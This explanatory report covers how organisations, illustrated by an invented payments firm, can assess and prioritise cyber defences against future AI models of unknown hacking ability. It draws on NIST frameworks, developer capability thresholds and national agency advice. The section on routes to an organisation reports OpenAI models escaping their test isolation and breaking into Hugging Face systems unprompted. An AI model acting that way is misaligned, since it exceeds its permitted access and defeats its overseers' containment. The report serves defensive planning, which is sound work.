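# How organisations assess cyber risk from a future AI model of unknown hacking ability

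## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

In a cyber risk assessment, an organisation decides which attacks on its computer systems to worry about most. The result is usually a ranked list, which managers use to divide money and staff time between defences. To rank attacks, assessors must estimate what attackers can do, and they have mostly based that estimate on past attacks.

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, have made past attacks a poorer guide to future risk. The best of them can already find unknown software flaws and write working attacks with little human direction, and their makers expect the next ones to be better. An organisation planning its defences for the next few years therefore has to allow for a model that does not exist yet, without knowing how well it will hack or who will control it.

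Security specialists disagree about what organisations should do about a future AI model whose hacking ability is unknown. Some would extend existing frameworks or do familiar, basic security work faster. Others calculate expected losses, start with the assets an organisation could not survive losing, or choose a class of attacker and build defences to withstand it. Still others think the larger danger is overspending on a threat that may never take the form people imagine. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the standard method still work, so the report explains that method first.

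### The standard method, applied to an invented company

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) gives a full public description of how to assess risk. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that writes technical standards and guidance, wrote it for federal bodies and encourages private companies to use it. NIST lists no later revision, so the current text is older than any large language model.

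The method has four elements. A threat is an event or circumstance that could do harm through a computer system, and a threat source, such as a criminal gang, is what causes it. A vulnerability is a weakness that the source could exploit. Impact is the size of the resulting harm. The assessor works out likelihood in three steps. The first is to judge how likely the attacker is to try, based on the attacker's capability, intent and choice of targets. The second is to judge how likely an attempt is to do harm, based on the attacker's capability and the organisation's weaknesses. The third is to combine the two judgements in a grid to get an overall likelihood. A second grid then combines likelihood with impact to give a level of risk. All of these ratings use a five-point scale from Very Low to Very High. NIST cautions that the likelihoods are scores based on evidence and expert judgement,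 not statistical probabilities.

An example helps here. Marlbeck Payments is a regional payments processor with 900 staff. The company is invented, and so is every figure attached to it. It moves money between shops and banks, and it depends on four things:

- a transaction ledger, which records who has paid whom;
- signing keys, the secret numbers with which Marlbeck proves to banks that a payment instruction is genuine;
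- an identity system, which controls who can log in to what;
- backups of all three.

These are Marlbeck's crown jewels, the few assets whose loss, theft or corruption would stop an organisation from doing what it exists to do. NIST's nearest phrase is "high-value assets". Marlbeck could carry on for a week without its website, but it could not operate if no bank trusted its ledger.

Suppose the company's assessor scores the risk that an intruder alters the ledger and destroys the backups. She rates the impact Very High. The attackers she knows about are criminal gangs, and she rates their chance of trying as Moderate and their chance of success as Low. In NIST's first grid, those two ratings give a Low overall likelihood. In the second, Low likelihood and Very High impact give a Moderate risk. A ransomware attack on the office computers, with High likelihood and High impact, is rated High,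 so it ranks above the attack on the ledger. That ranking is defensible as long as the gangs' skills stay at their current level.

### Which inputs fail

The calculation uses capability in both of its first two steps, so a mistake about it affects the result twice. The table below uses NIST's grids to score the same attack on Marlbeck's ledger and backups under three assumptions about the attacker. Impact is Very High in all three cases.

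| Assumed attacker | Will try | Will succeed | Overall likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs with today's skills | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
| A model that can defeat Marlbeck's defences, held by someone with no interest in Marlbeck | Very Low | Very High | Low | Moderate |
| The same model, cheap and open to many criminals | High | Very High | Very High | Very High |

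The first two rows get the same rating for opposite reasons, which the grid does not show. Only the third row moves the ledger to the top of the list, and Marlbeck has no data to help it choose between the second and third rows.

NIST faced a milder form of this difficulty in its 2012 guide, with advanced persistent threats, meaning skilled, well-funded attackers who get into a network and stay there. NIST acknowledges that the likelihood of such attacks can be very uncertain, and lets organisations assume anything from the worst case, in which the attack is certain to come some day, to the view that an event nobody has observed is unlikely. For an attack with Very High impact, those two assumptions give a risk of Very High and Moderate respectively. Another provision is more troubling for a future model, because it lets organisations drop an event from the assessment if they have identified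 no adversary capable of it. This is sensible when capability changes slowly, but for a model that nobody has built yet, it removes the event before anyone has scored its risk.

Vulnerability scores are only partly reliable when the attacker's ability is unknown. On NIST's scale, a weakness rates Very Low when the relevant protection is fully in place, tested and effective, but a protection that stops one attacker may not stop a more capable one. An inventory of known flaws also leaves out zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker has a fix. An attacker who can find new zero-days on demand has little need for the flaws on Marlbeck's list.

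Judgements about who would bother to attack rest on an assumption that the AI security firm Irregular calls attacker scarcity. Expert intrusion takes rare skill and a lot of time, so experts concentrate on the richest targets. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* gives the example of a software company with 50 staff, which faces little risk of an expert attack because experts have better uses for their time, "not because it is well defended". If models greatly reduce the skill and time needed for expert work, that company loses this protection, and so does a 900-person payments company. As evidence, Irregular reports that models are completing tasks that until recently only specialists could do, such as finding the flaw in an unusual digital signature scheme and then forging signatures with it. This is good evidence about skill but weaker evidence about how many attacks a company like Marlbeck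 will face, since that also depends on what attackers want and what they can earn elsewhere.

The estimate of impact is least affected by not knowing the model's ability, because impact depends mostly on what Marlbeck owns and does. Assessors normally treat the harm from the worst single event as the upper limit on total harm, but NIST points out that the total can exceed this limit when several risks come true together. An attacker able to work on the ledger, the identity system and the backups in parallel would create that situation.

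### How AI developers define dangerous capability

The companies that build frontier models have had to describe dangerous hacking ability before it arrived, because they promised to add safeguards once a model reached it. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the thresholds of the industry body's member companies as they stood in January 2026. In shortened form:

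| Developer | A model crosses the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Amazon | give a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of zero-days |
| Google DeepMind | give enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
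| Meta | break into a company-sized network protected to best practice, start to finish, without help; or find and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can patch them |
| Microsoft (Critical) | help a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or help a well-funded expert group carry out new strategies against hardened targets |
| OpenAI (High) | remove the bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
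| OpenAI (Critical) | find and build working zero-day attacks of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems with no human involved; or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal alone |

Meta also has a threshold for large-scale fraud, and Microsoft has lower levels. A hardened system is one whose owners have patched it, closed off what it does not need and tightened its settings.

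Two worries recur in the list: that a model will turn beginners into competent attackers, and that it will attack without a person directing it. Nearly every developer treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker. The wording is loose, and the Frontier Model Forum admits that there is no agreed meaning for "significant" help and little agreement on best practice in security. Marlbeck therefore cannot look up whether its network is the kind of "hardened target" a developer had in mind. The thresholds also concentrate on unskilled attackers and, with exceptions such as Microsoft's Critical level, leave out how much a model would help an elite team.

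OpenAI's High and Critical levels matter most here because the company has now declared a model to be at each. OpenAI distinguishes them by whether a model's capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm (High) or open new ones (Critical). Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model must have safeguards while it is still in development, whether or not OpenAI means to release it.

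The move from High to Critical was quick. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach High. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. An annual risk assessment completed in July would have been out of date by the autumn. The definitions of the levels may also change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI is revising the framework.

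### Three assumed cases

Thresholds that differ between companies and change within a year are hard to plan around. A planner can instead assume a few levels of capability, without assigning a probability to any of them, and work out what each would mean for the organisation. Three levels are enough for most purposes.

In the assisted case, AI speeds up human attackers, which is already common. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the audit office of the US Congress, describes an attacker who in June 2026 used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products, looking for versions that would escape detection. For Marlbeck, this means that the gangs it already knows would work faster and attack more often.

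In the autonomous case, a model breaks into hardened but unwatched networks without human help. Unwatched means no one is checking the alarms or trying to throw the intruder out. Models have done this in tests. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both OpenAI models had taken over a hardened, unwatched simulation of a company network without human help, although a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. A model first beat the institute's easier test network in April 2026, but that network was small and weakly defended, so the result did not show the autonomous case. Marlbeck could no longer rely on patches and tight settings to keep out a model with this ability, though an engineer who noticed it in time might still cut it off.

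The extreme case, which is hypothetical, is a model that does the same to well-defended networks with people and tools watching them. OpenAI's definition of a Critical rating specifies hardened targets and no human guidance, but it does not mention defenders who notice and respond, so a model could meet it without ever having faced any. The usual tests do not fill this gap. Developers often run them on a cyber range, a simulated network in which attacks are safe to try, and Frontier Model Forum lists the absence of defenders among the weaknesses of such exercises. Astra's rating therefore puts the autonomous case beyond serious doubt but does not establish the extreme case.

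### How such a model could reach an organisation

Marlbeck does not know how capable the model is or who has it. Who has it determines which protections outside the company still count.

The most familiar route is misuse of a public service, where an attacker opens an account with an AI company. GAO reports that in February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services in a widespread campaign, using passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices. The devices had weak passwords and no second login check, so the case shows that AI can help an attacker reach many targets more than it shows that AI can carry out sophisticated attacks. On this route, the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Marlbeck benefits from these measures but has no control over them and little means of checking how well they work.

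Those protections largely disappear once someone else holds the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A thief could copy them, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Whoever has them can run the model in private and try to train away its refusals. The measures OpenAI announced for Astra included stronger protection and encryption of weights, evidently to prevent theft. Irregular also describes a slower form of leakage, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers and so extracts part of its ability.

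A hostile state might also build its own hacking model. NIST has long included nation-states among its threat sources, so the method already covers this attacker, but Marlbeck would get less warning. OpenAI told the public about Astra's abilities before releasing it, while a state has good reason to keep its model secret. Marlbeck might first learn of such a model from an attack on itself or on someone else.

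The last route needs no malicious user. An AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions on its own to complete a task, can go further than anyone asked. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during an internal hacking test, the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Such an event doesn't fit well into NIST's categories, which score adversaries on capability, intent and targeting, and accidents on how far the effects spread. Marlbeck's assessor could give the agent a high score for capability but would have nothing to enter for intent.

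## Adapting the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The least disruptive way for an organisation to prepare for a future model is to keep its current security framework and change the order in which it does the work. The usual choice is the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a voluntary list of security outcomes for organisations of any size or sector. These outcomes do not depend on who is attacking. For example, Marlbeck can ask whether it checks its backups before restoring from them, regardless of whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a hostile state or an AI agent with no intent.

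One reason to keep the CSF is that a company that has used it for years has staff who know it, auditors and suppliers who refer to it, and records that show whether its security is improving. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public meeting on applying the CSF to AI, reports that the people NIST consulted felt strongly and consistently that NIST should build on existing practice and not invent a separate discipline. An industry risk register, described in the next section, also maps its entries to the CSF.

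There is also a technical argument, which is that much of the work that protects a network from a better attacker is familiar, such as limiting permissions, watching for intruders and keeping good backups. NIST gives the example of encryption, which works the same way on a model's weights as on other stored data. If AI mainly makes attacks faster and more frequent, an organisation can respond by doing this work sooner and in a different order. The argument is weaker if AI also changes how strong each protection has to be, because the CSF's outcomes do not specify strength.

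### How the framework works

NIST published the current version, CSF 2.0, in 2024. It has six functions:

- Govern: set strategy, policy and responsibilities.
- Identify: know what the organisation owns and what threatens it.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find attacks.
- Respond: act on them.
- Recover: restore what they damaged.

The functions divide into 22 categories and the categories into 106 subcategories, each of which is a short statement of an outcome. Each subcategory has a code, such as PR.AA-05, in which PR stands for the Protect function and AA for its category on identity and access. Organisations using the CSF choose how to achieve each outcome.

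An organisation applies the list by writing two profiles. The current profile records which outcomes it achieves now and how well. The target profile records what it wants to achieve, given its business, its legal duties and the threats it expects. The differences between the two are its gaps, which it ranks and turns into a plan with budgets and dates. A more capable attacker changes the target profile, so Marlbeck might have new gaps even if its security is as good as it was last year.

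Organisations in similar circumstances can start from a community profile, a version of the CSF with advice for those circumstances. NIST is writing one for AI.

### The draft Cyber AI Profile

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (2025) is a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues at NIST and MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government. On its web page, NIST now calls the same project the *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence", following a change in the US government's terms.

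The draft goes through all 106 subcategories three times, once for each of its focus areas:

- Secure covers protection of the organisation's own AI systems. For Marlbeck, that might be a model that looks for fraudulent payments.
- Defend covers the use of AI in security work, such as sorting alarms.
- Thwart covers defence against attackers who use AI.

Marlbeck needs Thwart most. Secure would help with one of the routes described earlier, the AI agent that goes further than anyone asked, but only if the agent is Marlbeck's own. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to give each AI system a traceable identity and only the permissions it needs, and to make a person responsible for its actions.

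The Thwart material starts with how AI-enabled attacks differ from other attacks. They are easy to launch, and defenders struggle to respond to their speed and scale within the usual time. The AI behind them can also adapt and improve its approach. Megas and colleagues expect many of these attacks to go unnoticed until defenders understand them better.

The draft describes several kinds of AI-enabled attack. Some target staff with convincing emails and faked voices or video. Others use new malware, such as programs that run only in a computer's memory, where many scanners miss them. In the most advanced kind, AI agents carry out the attack themselves, from scouting the network to stealing passwords and collecting data. The emails and malware belong to the assisted case, and the agents come close to the autonomous one. The draft does not discuss the extreme case.

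### How the draft sets priorities

Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each subcategory in each focus area. High means that an organisation should normally deal with the outcome first. Moderate outcomes come next. Foundational outcomes are generally important but may be less urgent, and the draft warns against reading the label as "low". The ranking is, in its own words, "a subjective exercise" based on experience and expert judgement, and organisations may change it to suit themselves. For Thwart, the priorities divide as follows:

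| Function | High | Moderate | Foundational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 3 | 10 | 18 |
| Identify | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Protect | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Detect | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Respond | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Recover | 0 | 3 | 5 |

Protect has the most outcomes rated High, including access control, staff training, software maintenance and logging. The six in Identify all belong to risk assessment, and several concern finding and fixing flaws. Recover has no outcomes rated High. This order makes sense if good prevention can still keep the attacker out.

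The Thwart tables often add little to the ordinary CSF. For 73 of the 106 subcategories, the entry is the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", sometimes followed by a reason for the priority. Eight of the 24 High outcomes are among them. Other entries are more specific. They advise organisations to:

- find and fix flaws faster than their existing policy requires;
- add layers of protection, such as a second login check;
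- keep unapproved and unscanned software off important systems;
- search each incident for signs that the attacker used AI;
- plan for more staff and training, because threats may change faster.

This is sensible advice for the assisted case, and much of it would help in the autonomous one. But it includes no numbers. A company that fixes serious flaws within 30 days would learn that it should be faster, but not whether ten days or ten hours would be fast enough.

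The repeated phrase is also a poor fit for Thwart. The draft defines it to mean that the organisation's existing security activities "are sufficient for AI systems". That definition suits Secure, which is about protecting a company's own AI, but a safeguard that is sufficient for that task can still fail to stop someone else's AI, which is the task in Thwart. Some entries say only that AI raises the level of threat while the controls an organisation needs stay the same. That may be true of the kinds of control, but the controls may need to be stronger.

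### Marlbeck's targets in the extreme case

Five outcomes are enough to show how the method would work for Marlbeck. The table gives a shortened version of each outcome, its Thwart priority in the draft, and what the draft adds to the standard phrase used in all five entries.

| Code | Ordinary outcome | Thwart priority | What the draft adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID.AM-05 | Rank assets by classification, criticality, resources and effect on the mission | Foundational | Nothing |
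| ID.RA-05 | Use threats, vulnerabilities, likelihoods and impacts to understand risk and decide what to deal with first | Moderate | Include the impact of AI-enabled attacks |
| PR.AA-05 | Set, enforce and review access permissions, giving people only what they need and dividing sensitive duties | High | Keep access policies strong against attacks that seek passwords and keys, for example by mass guessing |
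| DE.CM-01 | Monitor networks for signs of trouble | High | See the advice under Defend |
| RC.RP-03 | Check that backups are intact before restoring from them | Foundational | See the advice under Defend |

NIST sets no targets for the extreme case, so the targets below follow from the definition of that case. The details of Marlbeck's current arrangements are invented.

**Ranking assets (ID.AM-05).** In the extreme case, Marlbeck's list of four crown jewels is too short, because a capable intruder can reach an important system through an unimportant one. The target would also cover anything with a route to those four, such as administrators' laptops and the server that schedules the backups. The CSF includes ranking assets as an outcome but gives no method for doing it. A later section covers methods. Marlbeck would have to rank its assets first, despite the Foundational label, because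 the other four targets depend on knowing what to protect.

**Ranking risks (ID.RA-05).** The draft's advice to include the impact of AI-enabled attacks would not change Marlbeck's Moderate rating for an attack on the ledger and backups, because the impact was already Very High. Marlbeck is unsure about the likelihood. The CSF has a separate outcome for estimating likelihoods and impacts, ID.RA-04, and the draft rates it High, but the entry only recommends giving priority to risk analysis and to managing flaws. It gives no method for estimating the chance of an attack by an untested model.

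A target for the extreme case would require the assessor to score each crown jewel under all three assumed levels of capability. She could not drop an event just because no known attacker was able to cause it. She would also repeat the assessment whenever a developer announced a large jump in a model's hacking ability, without waiting for the annual review.

**Controlling access (PR.AA-05).** Suppose six administrators can each change the ledger and delete its backups, and Marlbeck reviews their rights once a year. The ordinary CSF outcome already implies that six is too many and that no one should hold both powers. According to the draft, this is urgent because attackers may steal or guess passwords. In the extreme case, a model might instead exploit a zero-day in the identity system and give itself any permissions, which would defeat every rule the system enforces at once.

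The target is therefore stricter, in that control of the identity system should not be enough to alter the ledger, use the signing keys or destroy the backups. Each of those actions would need at least one approval from outside the system, such as one from a second person using a separate device.

**Monitoring the network (DE.CM-01).** At night an outside firm watches Marlbeck's alarms and phones an engineer, who takes about 40 minutes to act. For improvements, the draft refers readers to Defend, which suggests AI tools that detect unusual patterns faster than people can, and AI agents that monitor the network and check defensive actions. These could help a lot in the assisted and autonomous cases. In the extreme case the attacker can, by definition, beat a network that people are watching, so Marlbeck could not rely on monitoring to protect the ledger.

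Monitoring could still limit the damage. One target would be equipment that cuts the ledger off from the network when it detects one of a few clear warning signs, without waiting for an engineer. Another would be a copy of the activity logs that an intruder could not alter, so that Marlbeck could later work out what had happened. The draft suggests automatic blocking and isolation under a Respond outcome, RS.MA-04, with Moderate priority. Every false alarm would stop payments, so Marlbeck would have to decide how many stoppages it could bear.

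**Checking backups (RC.RP-03).** Once a year Marlbeck restores a sample of files and checks that they open. That test would miss false entries an intruder had added to the ledger weeks earlier. The target would be a copy that nobody can change or delete over the network, kept for longer than an intruder is likely to stay hidden. Marlbeck would compare the restored ledger with the banks' own records before putting the ledger back into service, and would practise the whole process on clean machines.

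The draft's priorities fit the extreme case worst on backups. It rates this outcome Foundational and gives the same rating to PR.DS-11, which covers making, protecting and testing backups. It also refers to Defend, but the advice there is about testing backups of AI models and their data, which does not help Marlbeck. The low rating is reasonably defensible because the draft assumes that organisations already have a security programme, which should include sound backups, so AI gives them no special reason to hurry. But that does not help a company whose backups fall short. In the extreme case, prevention and detection may both have failed, and Marlbeck would have to rely on recovery.

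An organisation that followed the draft's order would improve access control and monitoring before its backups, which is defensible for the assisted case. To prepare for the extreme case, Marlbeck should rank its assets and improve its backups first, which the draft allows.

### What happened to the draft

Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and accepted feedback until 30 January 2026. NIST received more than 1,400 comments. It also held a workshop in January, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarised in August in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (2026). Participants discussed the difficulty of governing AI, the need for consistent terms, and how to keep the profile stable over time. They also asked for practical aids such as worked use cases.

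NIST held three online working sessions. The first, on 28 April, dealt with the priorities and the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply". The second, on 5 May, covered technical additions, including AI agents and zero trust, an approach in which a network checks every request, including those from inside it. The third, on 12 May, was about making the profile easier to use.

Commenters found the priorities unclear. According to NIST, they wanted better definitions, different labels, an extra level and an account of how NIST had reached its ratings. They also asked what it meant for one subcategory to have different priorities under Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST put forward four options:

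1. Keep the three levels and define them better.
2. Add a fourth level for work that should come before everything else.
3. Replace the priorities with a rating of how far AI changes the ordinary practice.
4. Remove the priorities altogether.

NIST prefers the last. It argues that priorities differ between sectors, may conflict with those in other CSF profiles and could soon be out of date because AI is changing quickly. It also sees a risk that a low rating could make it harder for a security team to get money for work its organisation badly needs. At Marlbeck, for example, a finance director could point to the Foundational label on backups and postpone the spending.

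These are good reasons to distrust a single ranking for everyone, but removing it would take away much of what the Thwart column offers. Marlbeck's entry for ranking assets, for example, would contain only the standard phrase. The second option might have served the company better, since its asset ranking and backups would both fit naturally in a level for prerequisites.

The phrase may change too. Some commenters thought it was ambiguous, and some worried that it hid how AI changes the risk. NIST prefers "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified." This wording is more candid because NIST says it found nothing to add, without implying that the usual practices are enough. But in its preferred definition of the new phrase, NIST still says that existing security activities "are sufficient for AI systems", though now only within acceptable risk.

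NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), the slides from the April meeting, list an initial public draft, a third workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version of the profile. In mid-November 2026, NIST still listed the project as "Reviewing Comments", and the only draft on its page was the one from December 2025. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold while that draft was under review. For now, an organisation that wants to use the profile has to work from a preliminary text whose priorities NIST may drop.

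### Related frameworks

Two other NIST projects have similar names but mostly different purposes. The AI Risk Management Framework is about using AI responsibly, including fairness and reliability as well as security. For security risks, it refers readers to other NIST frameworks, including the CSF. The AI framework would help Marlbeck decide whether its fraud-detection model treats customers fairly, but not how to withstand an attacker's model.

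The other project adapts SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of specific security controls, by producing overlays. Each overlay is a selection of controls adjusted for a particular use. NIST plans an introductory volume and four overlays, on predictive AI, generative AI, the development of secure AI systems, and AI agents, with work continuing into early 2027. The project starts from the premise that AI systems need largely the same controls as other software. The overlays are more detailed than the CSF, but they too cover the AI that an organisation builds or uses. The overlay on agents could matter to Marlbeck if Marlbeck gave an agent access to its payment systems.

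Outside the United States, many organisations use ISO/IEC 27005, the international guidance on managing information security risk. It is closer to NIST's 2012 risk assessment guide than to the CSF. An organisation first decides what level of risk it will accept, then identifies, analyses and treats its risks. It can look for risks by starting from possible events or from its assets and their weaknesses. Starting from events would let Marlbeck write down a scenario such as "an AI model alters the ledger and destroys the backups" before any attacker is able to carry it out. The company would still face the main difficulty of judging how likely the scenario was.

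The Cyber Assessment Framework, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is more like the CSF. Its main users are operators of essential services and the bodies that oversee them. It also lists outcomes, but adds indicators of good practice that help an assessor judge whether the organisation has achieved each one. A regulator can set a profile of the outcomes an organisation must achieve. Together, these make it harder to pass with a weak measure and prevent the organisation from deciding alone what is enough. But the indicators describe what experts regard as good practice today, and nobody can test that practice against a model that does not exist yet.

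### Whether a list of outcomes can set a level of protection

Critics of this approach can object that a list of outcomes doesn't specify how much protection is enough. For example, one company could claim to achieve PR.AA-05 with a written policy and a yearly review of passwords and permissions, while another could require two people and two separate devices for every sensitive action. Both could claim the same outcome, but only the second would have much chance against a highly capable model. CSF 2.0 does include four tiers, from Partial to Adaptive, but they describe how rigorously an organisation manages its risks, not what kind of attacker it could withstand.

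Profiles leave this judgement to the organisation on purpose, because a fixed level would be too high for a small shop and too low for a national payment system. Megas and colleagues advise organisations to weigh each measure against their own needs and risk tolerance (the amount of risk they are prepared to accept). In the Thwart column, they give High priority to setting and maintaining that tolerance (GV.RM-02) and note that AI-enabled threats may call for new recommendations about it.

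This answers part of the objection, because Marlbeck can find out how long it could survive without its ledger, which NIST cannot know. But to check a target against its risk tolerance, the company also needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed, and that depends on the unknown model. If the directors will accept no more than a 1% chance a year of losing the ledger for good, the CSF gives them a place to record that limit but no way to work out whether two approvals and an offline backup would meet it.

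The draft also contains loosely worded advice that organisations should adjust their risk tolerance "to match the current landscape" as threats change. This is reasonable if it means reviewing the tolerance often, but if Marlbeck took it to mean accepting more risk each time attackers improved, its target would fall as the danger rose, and its profile might never show a gap.

Marlbeck can avoid this by writing its targets as testable results that do not include a probability. For RC.RP-03, it might require staff to rebuild a correct ledger within 48 hours while an attacker controls the identity system. An exercise would show whether the company can do it. The CSF can record the time limit and the assumption about the attacker, but it does not provide them. To set them, Marlbeck would have to know how long the banks would wait and decide what to withstand.

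## Doing the basics faster

National cyber security agencies give simpler advice than NIST does. They tell organisations to do the security work they already know they should do, and to do it sooner. The agencies argue that AI shortens the time available for this work far more than it changes the work itself. If they are right, Marlbeck can start without estimating how capable a future model will be, because the first jobs are the same however capable it is.

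### What the agencies recommend

The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) signed the most prominent version of this advice, *The AI shift in cyber risk*, on 22 June 2026. They expect AI to transform attack and defence within months, and they recommend five measures that "are not new, but are now urgent". The right-hand column below applies each measure to Marlbeck, with invented details.

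| Measure | What Marlbeck might do |
|---|---|
| Reduce the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach | Take a test website and a disused supplier portal off the internet |
| Patch faster | Fix internet-facing systems within hours, without waiting for the monthly maintenance night |
| Deal with legacy systems that their makers no longer support | Replace the old server that sends files to two small banks |
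| Tighten identity and access controls | Cut the number of administrators who can change the ledger |
| Prepare for incidents | Rehearse a day on which nobody can trust the identity system |

The agencies expect new zero-days and accept that some attacks will succeed. Their fifth measure is therefore close to "assume breach", which means planning as though an attacker is already inside the network. They also tell leaders that having controls is not enough, and that leaders need to be confident the controls will work during a real incident.

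Singapore and New Zealand had given similar advice in April. The immediate steps in CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) include fixing every serious flaw on internet-facing systems, requiring a second login check for administrators, and disconnecting any exposed test system that the organisation cannot properly lock down. Over the longer term, it advises organisations to treat a critical patch as an urgent incident rather than routine maintenance. The agency had seen no sign at that point that attackers were misusing the new abilities.

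NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026) is more useful to managers, because much of it is questions they can ask their security staff. One is how the organisation's process for handling flaws would cope if it had to patch more often. Another is what the last incident exercise found. Marlbeck's directors could ask both now, and a vague answer might suggest that the organisation is poorly prepared.

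The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been the most specific about speed. It published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, the day the AI Security Institute announced that two models had taken over its hardened test network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC sets three priorities:

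1. Remove internet access from anything that does not need it, and patch what remains "within hours (rather than days)".
2. Take legacy systems offline. If staff cannot scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, they should assume that an attacker may already control it.
3. Strengthen everything else, with better logins, tested backups and practice at handling incidents.

The NCSC also thinks it is possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet existing official standards. It expects freely downloadable models to reach similar ability during 2027.

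Recent attacks support the agencies' view that the basics still matter. In November, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people but exploited no new weaknesses. The NCSC concluded that good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. This is strong evidence for the assisted case but weaker evidence about later ones, because the tools the NCSC described gave attackers no ability they would otherwise lack, and an agency can count only the attacks that somebody notices.

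### The "Mythos-ready" briefing

The agencies' lists are short and leave the planning to each organisation. Industry groups tried to fill in the plan in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that can find zero-days and turn them into working attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026), which it wrote with the SANS Institute, a security training body, and others, explains how to build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. AI Era's *Mythos-ready Security Program* describes three working parts:

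- ten triage questions, for finding out quickly where an organisation stands;
- a draft risk register, which is a table with one risk in each of its 13 rows, matched to the CSF and other frameworks;
- eleven priority actions, each with a time to start and a time horizon.

The start times improve on NIST's draft profile, in which NIST tells organisations to be faster without giving dates. However, they are only dates for beginning work, so an organisation cannot tell from them how much protection it will have when the work is done.

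Much of the briefing's advice is familiar. SecurityWeek's *‘Mythos-Ready’ Security* highlights dividing up the network, limiting what systems can send out of it, and strengthening logins. The less familiar advice concerns people. The briefing predicts that security teams will face more flaws, more new code and more attacks at once, and warns of burnout. It recommends using AI agents to find flaws and speed up repairs, and rehearsing several serious incidents in the same week.

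Marlbeck could turn two of these concerns into rows of its own register:

| | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Patches arrive faster than staff can install them | Several serious incidents happen in one week |
| Closest CSF function | Protect | Respond |
| Weak point today | 300 staff hours a month for patching | Three people able to lead a response |
| First action | Remove software nobody needs | Rehearse two incidents at once |
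| Start | This week | This month |

Row A depends mostly on how many patches the team has time to install. Suppose Marlbeck receives 40 serious patches a month, each takes six hours to test and install, and the team can handle 50. If software makers use AI to find flaws and the number of patches doubles to 80, the work rises from 240 hours a month to 480, and the backlog grows by 30 patches every month. Marlbeck then has to add staff, automate some of the testing or own less software, because telling the team to patch faster doesn't give it more hours. Owning less software is often the cheapest of the three.

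Marlbeck also has to choose which 50 patches to install. If 25 of the 80 affect internet-facing systems or its most critical systems, those come first and take 150 hours. The remaining 150 hours cover another 25, and 30 low-priority patches wait. Marlbeck can tolerate that delay for a month or two, but an old flaw in an office printer may eventually give an intruder a way in.

Row B shows a weakness in the standard method, which scores each risk separately. Ransomware on the office computers might occupy all three of Marlbeck's response leaders for four days. If an alarm sounded on the identity system during that time, nobody would be free to deal with it, and an intrusion that the team would normally stop in an hour could reach the ledger. A rehearsal would force the managers to decide beforehand which incident to abandon. Afterwards, they might also decide to pay an outside firm to stand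 by.

### How long defenders have

The argument for speed relies heavily on time to exploit, the time between a flaw becoming public and its first use in an attack. Writers on the briefing disagree on the figure. Ogou's *How to Build a "Mythos-Ready" Security Program* reports that the average fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to about 20 hours in 2026, while AI Era gives 9 hours for 2026. Elsewhere, Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI* gives just over a day, and Gerlach's *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* (2026) gives minus 23 hours.

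AI Era and Tom's Hardware both took their numbers from Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp, the head of security at the software company Sysdig. Ogou and Gerlach probably did too, since they start from the same 2.3 years. The site updates as new data come in, which would explain why its figure for the current year keeps changing.

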